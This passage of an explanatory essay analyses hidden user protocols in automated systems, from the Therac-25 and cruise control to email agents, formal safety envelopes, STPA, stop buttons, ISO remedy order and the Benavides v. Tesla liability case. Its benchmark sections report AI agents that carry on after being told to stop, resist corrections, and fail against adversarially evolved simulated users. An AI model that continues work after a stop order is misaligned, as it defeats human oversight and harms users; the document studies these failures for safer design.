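Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover users who are overloaded or who recall the wrong set of beliefs. He also did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. Simulators can include much more detail than this method but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to get the advantages of both.

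### When the display cannot settle the question

Even a user with correct beliefs may need information that the system does not show. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Degani and Heymann test whether a display and a manual give a user enough information to do a task without ambiguity.

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe how Degani had experienced the problem in his own car. On a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He then took an exit and released the pedal to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty.

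Andre and Degani divide the system into five states, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one, the cruise control is on but has no set speed. In another, it has a set speed, but the driver is overriding it with the pedal. The switches look the same in both states. When the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first state but stops slowing at 40 in the second. A driver who understood the system perfectly but had forgotten setting the speed could not tell which would happen.

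Moses and Shamo prove a similar result for the Therac-25. They call an operator's knowledge *adequate* if the operator can always tell when the system is in an unacceptable state. Because the screen looked the same whether or not the machine had processed an edit, no training could make the operator's knowledge adequate. In their model, an indicator that appears only after the machine has processed the edit solves the problem.

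Designers can apply this test to an agent without a formal proof by listing pairs of states in which the user should act differently, then checking whether the screen differs between the two. OpenClaw's typing indicator would have failed the test in early 2026 because it came on even while a message was waiting in the queue.

### Computing the safe deviations

Beliefs are hard to observe, but designers can also start from what users do. Meira-Góes and colleagues begin with the assumed user E and add actions, such as pressing a key at a point where the assumed nurse would not. If d is a set of added actions and E_d is the user who may also take them, a program looks for every d that satisfies

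$$M \parallel E_d \models P$$

and keeps only the largest, meaning those to which it cannot add another action without breaking P. Each of these is a *safe environmental envelope*. A machine may have several, because two actions can be harmless separately but dangerous together.

Trying every set quickly becomes impractical, since 30 possible additions make more than a billion sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead start by allowing every addition, then find the states from which the machine could break P and remove the additions that lead there. This took about five seconds for their model of the Therac-25 when they used a shortcut that skips redundant cases, but had not finished after five minutes without it.

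The researchers compared the Therac-25 with the older Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. An ordinary check found both machines safe when the nurse behaved as assumed. Both tolerated a nurse who pressed Enter repeatedly, but only the Therac-20 tolerated one who chose electrons, moved the cursor up and changed to X-rays. On the Therac-25, this nurse could fire the beam before the flattener was in place. The researchers then changed the software in their model to ignore all keys from the "beam ready" message until the turntable was in position, which made the Therac-25 as tolerant as the Therac-20.

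Meira-Góes and colleagues treat this fault as the one that caused the real overdoses, but the edit in the model is the reverse of the one at Tyler, where the turntable moved and the beam settings did not change. Making the keyboard wait for the turntable would probably not have prevented the Tyler overdoses. The calculation correctly showed that quick edits were dangerous, but a repair that works on a simplified model may not work on the real machine.

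The same program found hidden user protocols in other devices:

- **A voting machine** was safe only if voters who had entered their password confirmed their choice before leaving. Otherwise, a corrupt official could enter the booth, go back and change the vote, as happened in a real fraud in Kentucky.
- **A pump for pain medicine** tolerated a nurse who changed the settings before treatment or switched it off early, but not one who unplugged it unexpectedly. If the battery then ran out, the pump might fail to monitor the dose.
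- **A model of London's Oyster travel card** tolerated no deviations at all. Its safety property required passengers to tap in and out with the same card.

The researchers expected the voting machine to tolerate more deviations under a weaker rule, which only prevented the official from confirming a vote, than under a rule that also prevented the official from selecting one. The results were identical, because an official who could confirm a vote could also select one. They suggest having the machine ask for the password again at confirmation.

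Most added actions make no practical sense, such as a machine unloading a part it never received. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to filter these out with language models. The model reads a description of the system and proposes plausible deviations, and an exact search then tests every combination of them. For the Therac-25, there were 64 possible steps in the nurse's routine. GPT-5.2 proposed nine deviations, of which the researchers judged six feasible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 21, of which they judged eight feasible. The search found that the machine tolerated seven of GPT-5.2's nine deviations together, but did not tolerate the nurse choosing the mode again.

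An implausible proposal mostly wastes computing time, though the waste can be serious. Claude's 26 proposals for a small factory make about 67 million combinations, and the search had not finished after 24 hours. A missing proposal is worse because the search never tests it. Only five of the feasible Therac-25 deviations appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least three that Claude found, and Claude missed at least one that GPT-5.2 found. Newer models may miss fewer, but combining several models' lists is an easy precaution.

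### An email agent worked through by hand

Suppose an email agent is *idle* until it receives a request. It then starts *working*, searches the inbox for old mail and asks for permission to delete what it found. While *awaiting approval*, it waits for the user to answer. If the user says "yes", the agent returns to working and deletes the mail. If the user says "stop", it becomes idle again. The harness holds messages that arrive while the agent is working until the run ends, except that it saves a "yes" typed during the search and uses it to answer the permission request when it appears.

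The assumed user sends a request, waits for the question, answers "yes" or "stop", and waits again. Property P is that after a "stop", the agent deletes nothing until the user next says "yes". P always holds with this user because "stop" can arrive only when the agent is waiting for approval.

The table adds actions that the assumed user never takes.

| Added user action | What the harness does | Does P hold? |
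|---|---|---|
| Sends another request while the agent works | Holds it until the run ends | Yes |
| Sends "stop" during the search | Holds it, then asks for approval as usual | Yes |
| Types "yes" during the search | Saves it and uses it to answer the question | Yes |
| Types "yes" and then "stop" during the search | Answers the question with the saved "yes" and holds the "stop" | **No** |
| Sends "stop" during the deletion | Holds it until the deletion ends | **No** |

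In the fourth row, the user approves in advance and then types "stop" during the search, but the agent deletes the mail anyway. Either message would be harmless without the other, so the agent has two envelopes. Both allow extra requests. One also allows "stop" during the search, and the other also allows an early "yes". Neither allows "stop" during the deletion, because that breaks P by itself.

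A program can check this by tracking the agent's stage (idle, searching, awaiting approval or deleting), whether another request is waiting, whether the harness has saved a "yes", and whether the user's latest instruction was "stop". That makes at most 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. P fails if, in any reachable combination, the agent is deleting and the latest instruction was "stop".

P holds in the third row even though the user approved a question that had not yet appeared. Designers who worry about this need a second property, such as that the agent deletes only mail the user has seen listed. The early "yes" violates that property. An envelope therefore covers only the kinds of harm that designers thought to specify.

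### Asking when each command is unsafe

These searches need a precise description of the machine, which a team may not have early in a project. Leveson's *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can work from a diagram of who controls what. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas explain that analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could cause them. Analysts then draw the controllers, which may be people or software, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives.

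For each command, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous for the controller to fail to give it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to end it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for possible causes of each dangerous case, including a controller's false belief about the process it controls. For the email agent, these questions might produce this table.

| How the command could be unsafe | User's "yes" | User's "stop" |
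|---|---|---|
| Not given | A harness with a time limit goes ahead without an answer | The user doesn't notice the deletion |
| Given | The list includes a contract the user needs | The agent leaves a half-finished change to the mailbox |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The user answers before the question appears, or after the inbox has changed | The deletion has already started |
| Ended too soon or too late | The approval also covers the next batch of mail | Compaction removes the "stop", and the agent resumes |

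Several of these entries are missing from the 32 combinations above, which do not include time limits, batches or compaction. So STPA can reveal omissions in the formal description. But STPA alone cannot show whether the software allows a particular sequence, and two teams using it may think of different hazards.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers use STPA to identify hazards in an agent's work, then turn the resulting requirements into rules about data flows and the order of tool calls that software can enforce. The paper is a short proposal, so it offers little evidence about how many hazards this process would find or miss.

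### Simulated users who do not cooperate

Designers can test the whole agent, including the language model, which the formal descriptions leave out. But simulated users are usually helpful, like those in the study by Laban and colleagues, and may follow the protocol the designer is trying to discover. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for more difficult users in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*.

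Their method, TIPER, starts with a benchmark's ordinary simulated user. A language model reads transcripts of that user's conversations with an agent, looks for a weakness in the agent, and rewrites the user's general instructions to exploit it. The method keeps a new version if the agent does worse with it, then repeats the process. The researchers then test the final version on tasks that were not used in the search.

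The simulated user must still pursue the assigned goal and get the facts right. Otherwise, the search could lower the agent's score by making the task impossible. Xie and colleagues found that the simulated user had made an error critical to the task in 244 of 872 conversations (28%) from an earlier benchmark with varied users.

They repeated the search for seven agents in four subject areas, and the average score fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. The table shows two of the subject areas.

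| Agent | Telecom, ordinary user | Telecom, TIPER user | Maths, ordinary user | Maths, TIPER user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 56.2% | 89.9% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.1% | 69.8% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8% | 44.4% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90.1% | 53.1% | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4% | 54.9% | 49.6% | 35.7% |
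| MUSE-Glimmer | 80.9% | 49.4% | 50.4% | 39.5% |

With ordinary simulated users, GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4 at telecom and slightly worse at maths. With awkward users, it did far better at both. A designer who chose GPT-5.4 for its maths score would have been relying on real users to behave like the ordinary simulated ones.

Users with preset difficult traits, such as being emotional or going off topic, revealed less, and some raised an agent's score. TIPER's users lowered scores the most in all eight direct comparisons. Human reviewers examined 150 of the resulting failures, judged the task still valid in 148, and found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143.

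Xie and colleagues compared 139 successful conversations with failed ones on the same tasks to see which user behaviours went with which mistakes. When users made requests a little at a time, GPT-5.4 tended to consider only some of the options or to assume that it lacked a tool. When users gave few details or didn't correct its wrong assumptions, it often relied on what they reported without checking it. These associations don't prove that the behaviours caused the mistakes, but they suggest protocols worth investigating, such as having users mention every requirement before the agent starts comparing options.

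The results also depend on which model plays the user. In telecom, one set of instructions lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 also played the user, but by only 4.3 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Xie and colleagues did not measure how faithfully each model followed the instructions, so a small drop may mean that the simulated user wasn't awkward enough. Designers should try several models in the role.

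None of the main behaviours in their analysis involved timing, such as whether users type while the agent works. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering this, with 67 of its 1,072 simulated scenarios about interruptions. An agent might be running an irrigation system or dispensing medication when someone orders it to stop or pause. A simulated user then presses it to continue, perhaps because the work is nearly finished, but is not allowed to claim that anyone has lifted the order. The agent fails if it carries on, even if it says that it has paused.

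Each of the 12 models faced these scenarios twice, once with a prompt that stressed trust and once with a warning about safety. According to one of the judges, the model Llama-4-Maverick, the agents failed 12.3% of the time on average. Llama-3.3-70B accounts for much of this, with a failure rate of 91%, while the other 11 models averaged about 5%. GLM-5.1 and two Claude models never failed. For zero failures in 134 attempts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

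$$\frac{1.96^2}{134+1.96^2} \approx 2.8\%,$$

so even a perfect result is compatible with roughly one failure in 36 similar attempts, if the attempts are independent.

The results are also uncertain because judges disagree. One related category covers agents that resist or delay corrections. Its average failure rate was 84.7% when Llama-4-Maverick was the judge, but it was among the lower-risk categories when the study's main judge, GPT-5.4, scored it. In a separate check of 160 transcripts from all categories, pairs of people agreed on whether the agent had behaved safely in only 80% of them.

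The scenarios also lasted at most four exchanges. When the researchers allowed up to ten exchanges in a sample of 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe outcomes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In scenarios about mistakes that build up over a long task, the share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. A designer who tests only short tasks may miss these failures.

More importantly for unstated protocols, the agents in these scenarios had received the order to stop, so the tests measure whether a model obeys, not whether the harness delivers the message in time. A model that passed every test could still delete an inbox while the user's "stop" waited in a queue.

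### Looking for near misses in logs

Real users do things that neither designers nor simulated users think of, as students did when they blew fuses on the Therac-20. Developers of AI agents can look for such behavior in logs without waiting for complaints. Logs can show how often people send messages during a run, approve a request within a fraction of a second of seeing it, repeat "stop" in different words, or undo a change they have just approved. Most of these actions will have caused no harm, but they show that real users act outside E. A designer can then add these actions to the formal description and check whether they could ever cause harm.

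This works only if the harness records when the user sent each message, when the model received it, and what was on the user's screen. Yue's screenshot shows when she sent her messages, but not whether or when the model received them. Even a complete log leaves out people who gave up on the product and sequences that no one has tried yet. Logs of private email or medical calls also contain sensitive information, which limits how many people can study them.

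### What designers can check exactly

The methods have different blind spots, so a team that uses only one should know what it is leaving out.

| Method | What it covers well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing beliefs with the machine | Every state of the simplified system, for one supposed belief | Other beliefs, and users who are distracted |
| Safe envelopes | Every combination of the user actions included | Actions and faults that the description leaves out |
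| STPA | Timing, people and organisations, without a formal description | Hazards the analysts don't think of |
| Simulated users | The complete agent, including its model | Rare failures, and behaviour the simulator cannot imitate |
| Logs | Behaviour nobody imagined | Events nobody recorded, and those that haven't happened yet |

Designers can analyse the harness with exact methods because it follows written rules. They can list what happens to a message in each state, how long an approval lasts and which tools are available in plan mode. They have no such list for the language model, so they can only sample its behaviour.

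Designers can still prove something useful about the combination by assuming that the model may request any tool at any time. Rushby similarly allows physically impossible sequences of events in his autopilot. If a dangerous state is unreachable even with these extra possibilities, it is unreachable without them. Suppose the email agent's harness blocks every deletion after "stop" until the next "yes", whatever the model requests. The proof then holds even if the model misunderstands the user, provided the real code matches the description.

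If the harness recognises only "stop" and a user writes "leave my inbox alone", the model has to interpret the sentence, and designers can only estimate from samples how often it will do so correctly. Similarly, with compaction, designers can check exactly when the harness will summarise a conversation and whether it copies certain instructions unchanged, but they can only estimate from samples how often the model's summary will leave out other instructions.

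## Should an assumption be documented, enforced or removed?

Designers who have found a user protocol can tell users about it, build something that makes users follow it, or change the system so that breaking it does no harm. Engineers of machinery and medical devices have a rule about which to try first.

### The order of remedies

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, sets out three steps. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition with the same text, requires designers to take them in this order:

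1. *Inherently safe design* eliminates a hazard or reduces its risk through the features of the machine itself.
2. *Safeguarding* adds guards and protective devices, such as interlocks, where the design alone is not enough.
3. *Information for use* warns people about the remaining risk and explains how to work safely.

Designers may not use information as a substitute for safe design or guards. A safe design is likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail, and people can get around them or may ignore instructions. Only safe design can eliminate a hazard completely.

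ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same order. Two examples in BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* concern devices that are dangerous to reuse. The manufacturer should first try to design the device so that nobody can reuse it, and a warning against reuse comes last. Both standards also require designers to check whether a remedy has created new risks.

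BSI lists alarms as protective measures, the second step, while ISO 12100 treats warning signals as information, the third. An agent's permission prompt is similarly hard to classify. It works like an interlock because the harness cannot act until somebody clicks, but the click protects users only if they have read the prompt. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command, so designers should probably treat a prompt as information.

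Neither standard was written for email or coding agents. ISO 12100 covers machines with moving parts and excludes damage to property, so a lost inbox is outside its scope. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, keeps the three steps and notes that the same process can be used for other kinds of risk. According to IBF Solutions, that draft failed its vote in October 2025, and a third draft followed in summer 2026.

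### How well do warnings work?

ISO 12100 cites "experience" on this point and gives no figures. Research on consumer health warnings is mixed. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (2025) includes a review, at high risk of bias, in which compulsory warnings on alcohol were not associated with any change in drinking, although people's intentions changed. *Sugary drink warnings* (2020) pooled the results of experiments and found that warnings reduced purchases.

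These studies are only an analogy, because buying a drink is very different from supervising an agent. The standard for success also differs. A label may be worthwhile if it leads one shopper in ten to choose water, but a safety claim that depends on every user waiting is false even if a notice gets nine in ten to wait.

Written rules also failed at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that the operating manual told staff to keep the chemical refrigerated and never to fill the tanks more than halfway, but staff followed neither rule. An audit two years before the release had reported many of the plant's faults, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

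ISO 12100 requires designers to consider when the user will need a warning, and it prohibits signs that say only "Danger". Instructions should explain both how and why, which AECL's letter about the cursor key did not do. Designers should also avoid giving so many signals that people start disabling them.

### Four ways to handle a message during a run

Suppose an agent's harness relies on the user not sending a message during a run. In the earlier example, a command deletes 2,000 emails at ten a second, and the user objects after 20 seconds, when 200 are gone. The table compares four designs, assuming that the harness holds ordinary messages until the run ends.

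| Design | What the user can do after 20 seconds | Emails lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| A notice says that the agent reads messages only when it finishes | Send a message, which waits | 2,000 |
| The input box locks during a run | Nothing | 2,000 |
| A stop button ends the command within a second | Press the button | About 210 |
| Deleted mail stays in a recovery folder for 30 days | Send a message, which waits, then restore the mail | None, if the user restores it in time |

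The notice takes almost no effort to add and may stop the user from waiting for a reply that isn't coming. But it prevents damage only if the user has another way to stop the agent, such as shutting down the computer.

The locked box fully enforces the assumption but doesn't prevent any mail from being deleted. It can also make the design look safe in a formal check. The property used earlier was that after a "stop", the agent deletes nothing until the next "yes". If nobody can send "stop", the agent can never violate that property. Designers would need to check something closer to what users care about, such as being able to halt any deletion within two seconds.

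The stop button limits the loss only if the user is watching. The recovery folder also protects a user who is asleep. It removes the original assumption, because it no longer matters whether the message arrives during or after the run.

A simpler way to make late messages less dangerous is to have the harness delete mail in batches of 50 and pause before the next batch whenever a message is waiting, whatever it says. The user in the example would then lose at most 50 more emails and wouldn't need to know a special stop phrase. The drawback is that even "thanks, looks good" would pause the work until the model had read it.

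### When locking the input helps

A lock solved the problem in Meira-Góes and colleagues' model of the Therac-25. In the repair described earlier, the terminal ignores all keys until the turntable is in position. This imitates the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, which in the model hold the machine in an intermediate "switching mode" until the flattener is in place. The researchers changed only the terminal to avoid the cost of extra hardware.

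This lock works because it blocks the command that would start the dangerous action. The beam is off while the keyboard is locked, so the nurse loses only a little time. The locked input box instead blocks the command that would stop the agent, so the agent keeps deleting mail. Designers can therefore lock inputs that start something dangerous, but they should leave users a way to stop it. A useful example is ignoring the Enter key for a moment after a permission prompt opens.

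The modelled repair does not cover the Tyler accidents, and it has other limits. It relies on the terminal's software working correctly, but the real machine's software sometimes skipped a safety check. A separate hardware interlock, which the FDA required, would not have that fault. The repaired terminal also displays "beam ready" before the nurse can fire the beam. A nurse who presses "b" and sees nothing happen may think the keyboard is broken, so it would be better to delay the message as well.

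### Stopping an agent without going through the model

Under ISO's draft rules for machinery, an emergency stop control must be easy to see and reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new hazards. The stop command stays in force until somebody resets it at the place where it was given. Resetting permits a restart but does not cause one.

An agent's stop button could follow the same rules. Pressing it would end the running tool call and make the harness refuse any others, even if a waiting message or a scheduled job tried to start a new run. Only the user could lift the stop, and compaction could not erase it because it would not be part of the conversation. OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases, by contrast, still depends on the user's wording.

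For groups of machines with several stop controls, ISO 12100 also requires that it be obvious which machines each control affects. The equivalent for an agent is to show whether the stop button also stops its helper agents and any programs it has left running in the background.

Stopping immediately can do harm too. An agent that is changing a hotel reservation may have cancelled the old room but not yet booked the new one. Designers have to decide for each tool whether the agent should stop at once or at the next safe point, and what it should tell the user about unfinished work.

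The companion report on managing the risks of agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles. The distinction is useful because someone can watch an agent closely without being able to stop it.

### Other design patterns and what they cost

A harness can make deletions reversible by moving files to a recovery folder, or delay outgoing email by ten minutes. Recovery copies take up space and keep data that the user may have wanted to destroy. Delays slow down work that depends on a reply. Some actions, such as a payment or a message that somebody has already read, are hard or impossible to reverse. Restoring an old version of a file can also overwrite the user's later changes.

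If the harness asks for approval again whenever the facts have changed, users of a busy shared folder may have to answer repeatedly. If a user approved deleting 40 old files before a colleague added a contract, the harness could instead delete only the files on the original list that nobody had changed since the approval. Somebody could still edit a file between the check and the deletion, unless the storage system does both in a single step.

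The screen can show whether a message is still waiting or the harness has passed it to the model. This takes little work to add, but it helps only users who look. A model can also receive a correction and still get the task wrong, which the status wouldn't show.

If nobody answers a question, the agent can default to leaving the action undone and continue with harmless work. ISO's draft similarly mentions devices that prevent a machine from operating when nobody is at the controls. With this default, the user may come back in the morning to an unfinished job. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for instance if the agent is responsible for watering a greenhouse in a heatwave. The designer therefore has to choose a default for each action, and the agent should ask its questions before the user leaves.

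A harness can include interlocks, such as refusing to delete an email unless it was on a list the user approved. An interlock works even if the model misunderstands the user, but it also blocks some legitimate work, and people look for ways around controls that slow them down. Leveson counts slow approvals, which led engineers to bypass the process, among the causes of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Designers can make workarounds less tempting by using interlocks only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

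### What a written assumption should contain

Most of these patterns leave some assumption in place, and developers need a record of it. ISO 12100 requires designers to document the relevant assumptions behind a risk assessment, but not to give that document to the customer, so users need a separate notice.

Designers may overlook hazards that another protective measure already covers, such as the software fault that the Therac-20's circuits concealed, so they should list these hazards too.

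Leveson proposes using such records to look for problems before an accident. A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that an assumption is false or becoming less reliable. For each indicator, the record should give the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it fails. Leveson advises deciding on the response in advance because people tend to explain away bad news. A named person should be responsible, possibly someone outside the project who is not under pressure to meet its deadlines.

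The record can also include *signposts*, which are expected changes that should trigger a new review. Leveson chooses which assumptions to include by asking whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This avoids relying on probability estimates such as AECL's one in 100 billion.

Here is a hypothetical entry for the email agent, after its designers have added a stop button and a recovery folder.

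| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour required | The user sends no correction between approving a deletion and the end of the run. |
| Why the design needs it | The harness holds messages until the run ends. |
| Harm if it fails | The agent deletes mail after the user has told it not to. |
| Existing protection | A stop button outside the conversation, and 30 days to restore deleted mail. |
| How to detect failure | Log when the user sends each message and when the model receives it. Count the runs in which the agent deletes mail between those times. |
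| When to check | Every week, and after any change to the message queue. |
| Response to failure | Contact affected users while they can still restore their mail. If it happens in more than one run in 1,000, turn off bulk deletion until the harness pauses for waiting messages. |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the message queue, with checks by someone on another team. |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or before the agent gets any tool whose effects users cannot undo. |

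The entry also reveals a new assumption, that users will notice missing mail within 30 days. That needs an entry of its own.

Documenting assumptions seems feasible. Leveson documented the assumptions behind TCAS II, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and found the effort reasonable, though she calls this experience anecdotal. At a water treatment plant, researchers using a related method found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and the plant adopted 14. These cases suggest that the method can find things to monitor, but they don't show how many accidents it prevents.

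More measurements do not necessarily help. NASA was collecting 600 a month on the shuttle programme before the Columbia accident, and none helped to predict it. The entry above needs only one count, chosen because it shows whether a particular assumption has failed.

### What developers disclose about stopping

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 widely used agents. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Another four had no documented stop option even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use.

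Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. This enforced the assumption about messages much as a locked input box would.

Supervision varied too. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents did so only for high-risk steps such as payments. Five agents had a mode for watching critical actions live, and ten showed detailed traces of what they were doing. For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

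The researchers did not test the agents, and their information dates from the end of 2025. An agent without a documented stop option may still have one, and developers may have added stop options since. A documented option may also do less than users expect, as OpenClaw's stop words probably did for Yue. It would be more useful for developers to disclose whether stopping ends the running command, what happens to waiting messages and which actions the user can reverse.

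### When to leave a convention in place

Removing an assumption can do more harm than good. If a voice agent waits longer before replying, it interrupts fewer people who stutter, but everyone has to wait longer. Letting each user set the delay may be better than giving everyone the same long one.

A remedy can also replace one assumption with another. Automatic permission checks require less attention from users but need them to word things more precisely. Delivering messages during a run, as Amp does, helps users who are correcting a mistake but not those who send the next task and expect it to wait.

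ISO's draft allows designers to leave tolerable risks in place, broadly meaning those that further feasible measures would not reduce significantly. A convention is a good candidate to leave alone if breaking it does little harm, the user will notice the mistake quickly, and the mistake is easy to correct.

If an agent only reads web pages and writes a summary, a label saying "the agent will read this when it finishes" is probably enough for messages the user sends during the run. The worst likely result of the delay is a summary that needs another draft. If the developer later lets the same agent email the summary to clients, the label will still be accurate but no longer enough, because a correction that waits until the end may arrive after the email has gone.

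## Who is at fault when a user breaks an unstated convention?

When a correction reaches an agent too late, somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to delete duplicate medication reminders. A receptionist sees it deleting reminders that patients need and types "please stop". The harness interrupts the agent only when the whole message is "stop", so it queues hers and the agent keeps deleting reminders. A patient who gets no reminder misses several doses and falls ill.

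Five parties are involved in this hypothetical accident: the model's developer, the harness's maker, the clinic that deployed the agent, the receptionist who used it, and the patient, who did not use it. One person can have several of these roles. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email, was the user, the deployer and the person who suffered the loss.

### Cause, blame and liability

A person is *causally* responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. The receptionist's "please", the harness's short list of stop phrases, and the clinic's decision to let an agent change live reminders were all causes in this sense.

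Moral responsibility also depends on what the person could have known and whether they could reasonably have acted differently. The receptionist had no reason to think a polite word would matter, just as the Therac-25 operator at Tyler had no reason to think her typing speed would matter.

*Legal* responsibility determines who has to pay or face a penalty. It can differ from the other two because some laws impose *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless.

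### Defects, warnings and misuse in US law

Product liability law in the United States is mostly state law, so it varies by state. Florida's rules applied in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a driver who took his eyes off the road while using Tesla's Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out those rules in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where she decided which claims could go to a jury.

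Florida courts use two tests for a defective design:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk and utility:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.

The clinic's agent might fail both. Most people would expect "please stop" to stop it, and a stop button would have been a reasonable alternative.

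A product can also be defective because of a poor warning. Florida law requires a warning to make clear what harm could follow, not just give instructions. A manufacturer does not have to warn people about a danger that is obvious or that they already know about. Someone who never read a warning usually can't win a claim about its wording, but may still have a case if the manufacturer put it where people were unlikely to see it.

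*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the manufacturer did not intend but could reasonably have predicted. Designers have to allow for it, but they don't have to make a product that can never hurt anyone. A manufacturer can be liable even if the defect was not the main cause of an injury, as long as it was a substantial factor. The jury can then divide the fault between the parties by percentage.

These rules mainly protect people from physical injury and damage to their property. US courts often leave purely financial losses to contract law, so a user who loses business because an agent deleted an inbox may have to rely on terms of service that the company wrote.

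### The driver who dropped his phone

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but it would not exceed 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62, and Autopilot kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

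McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

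McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. He knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause. The victims' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

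The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's design had encouraged him to look away. They pointed to three features:

- **Where it worked:** the manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. General Motors already used maps to restrict a similar system to suitable roads.
- **How it checked attention:** the car sensed force on the steering wheel and could not tell where the driver was looking.
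- **How drivers could reset it:** after repeated warnings, the car locked Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had triggered this lock 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again.

Tesla replied that drivers of this type of car were supposed to decide when to use each feature, and that no car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash. Its lawyers said the victims were really complaining that Autopilot did not prevent drivers from being irresponsible.

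The victims' expert, Mary Cummings, attributed the crash to McGee's complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. The evidence about the resettable lock is more specific. It shows that Tesla's software had recorded his inattention many times and kept letting him continue.

### Was the danger obvious?

The user protocol in this case was to watch the road and be ready to take over, and Tesla stated it repeatedly. Drivers know that looking away is dangerous, but Judge Bloom held that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find that danger was not obvious.

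Tesla had stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he didn't think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. The judge still considered these claims because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

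McGee described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. So he could have fully understood his legal duty and still been wrong about what the car would do if he neglected it. The pilot of Asiana 214 similarly misplaced his trust in the autothrottle.

The screen displayed messages telling McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida called such messages "more akin to instructions than warnings" because they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. The owner's manual described these dangers at length, but McGee hadn't read it, which would normally have defeated a claim about the manual's wording. The judge left the question to the jury because the manual was electronic and Cummings had testified that it was hard to access.

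These rulings did not establish that Tesla was at fault, because at that stage a judge has to interpret the evidence in favour of the party resisting the motion and decide only whether a jury could reasonably agree with that party. The judge rejected a claim that McGee's particular car had a manufacturing defect. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account from a law firm on the defence side, the main questions at trial were whether the design was defective and whether Tesla's marketing justified punitive damages.

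### How the award reached $243 million

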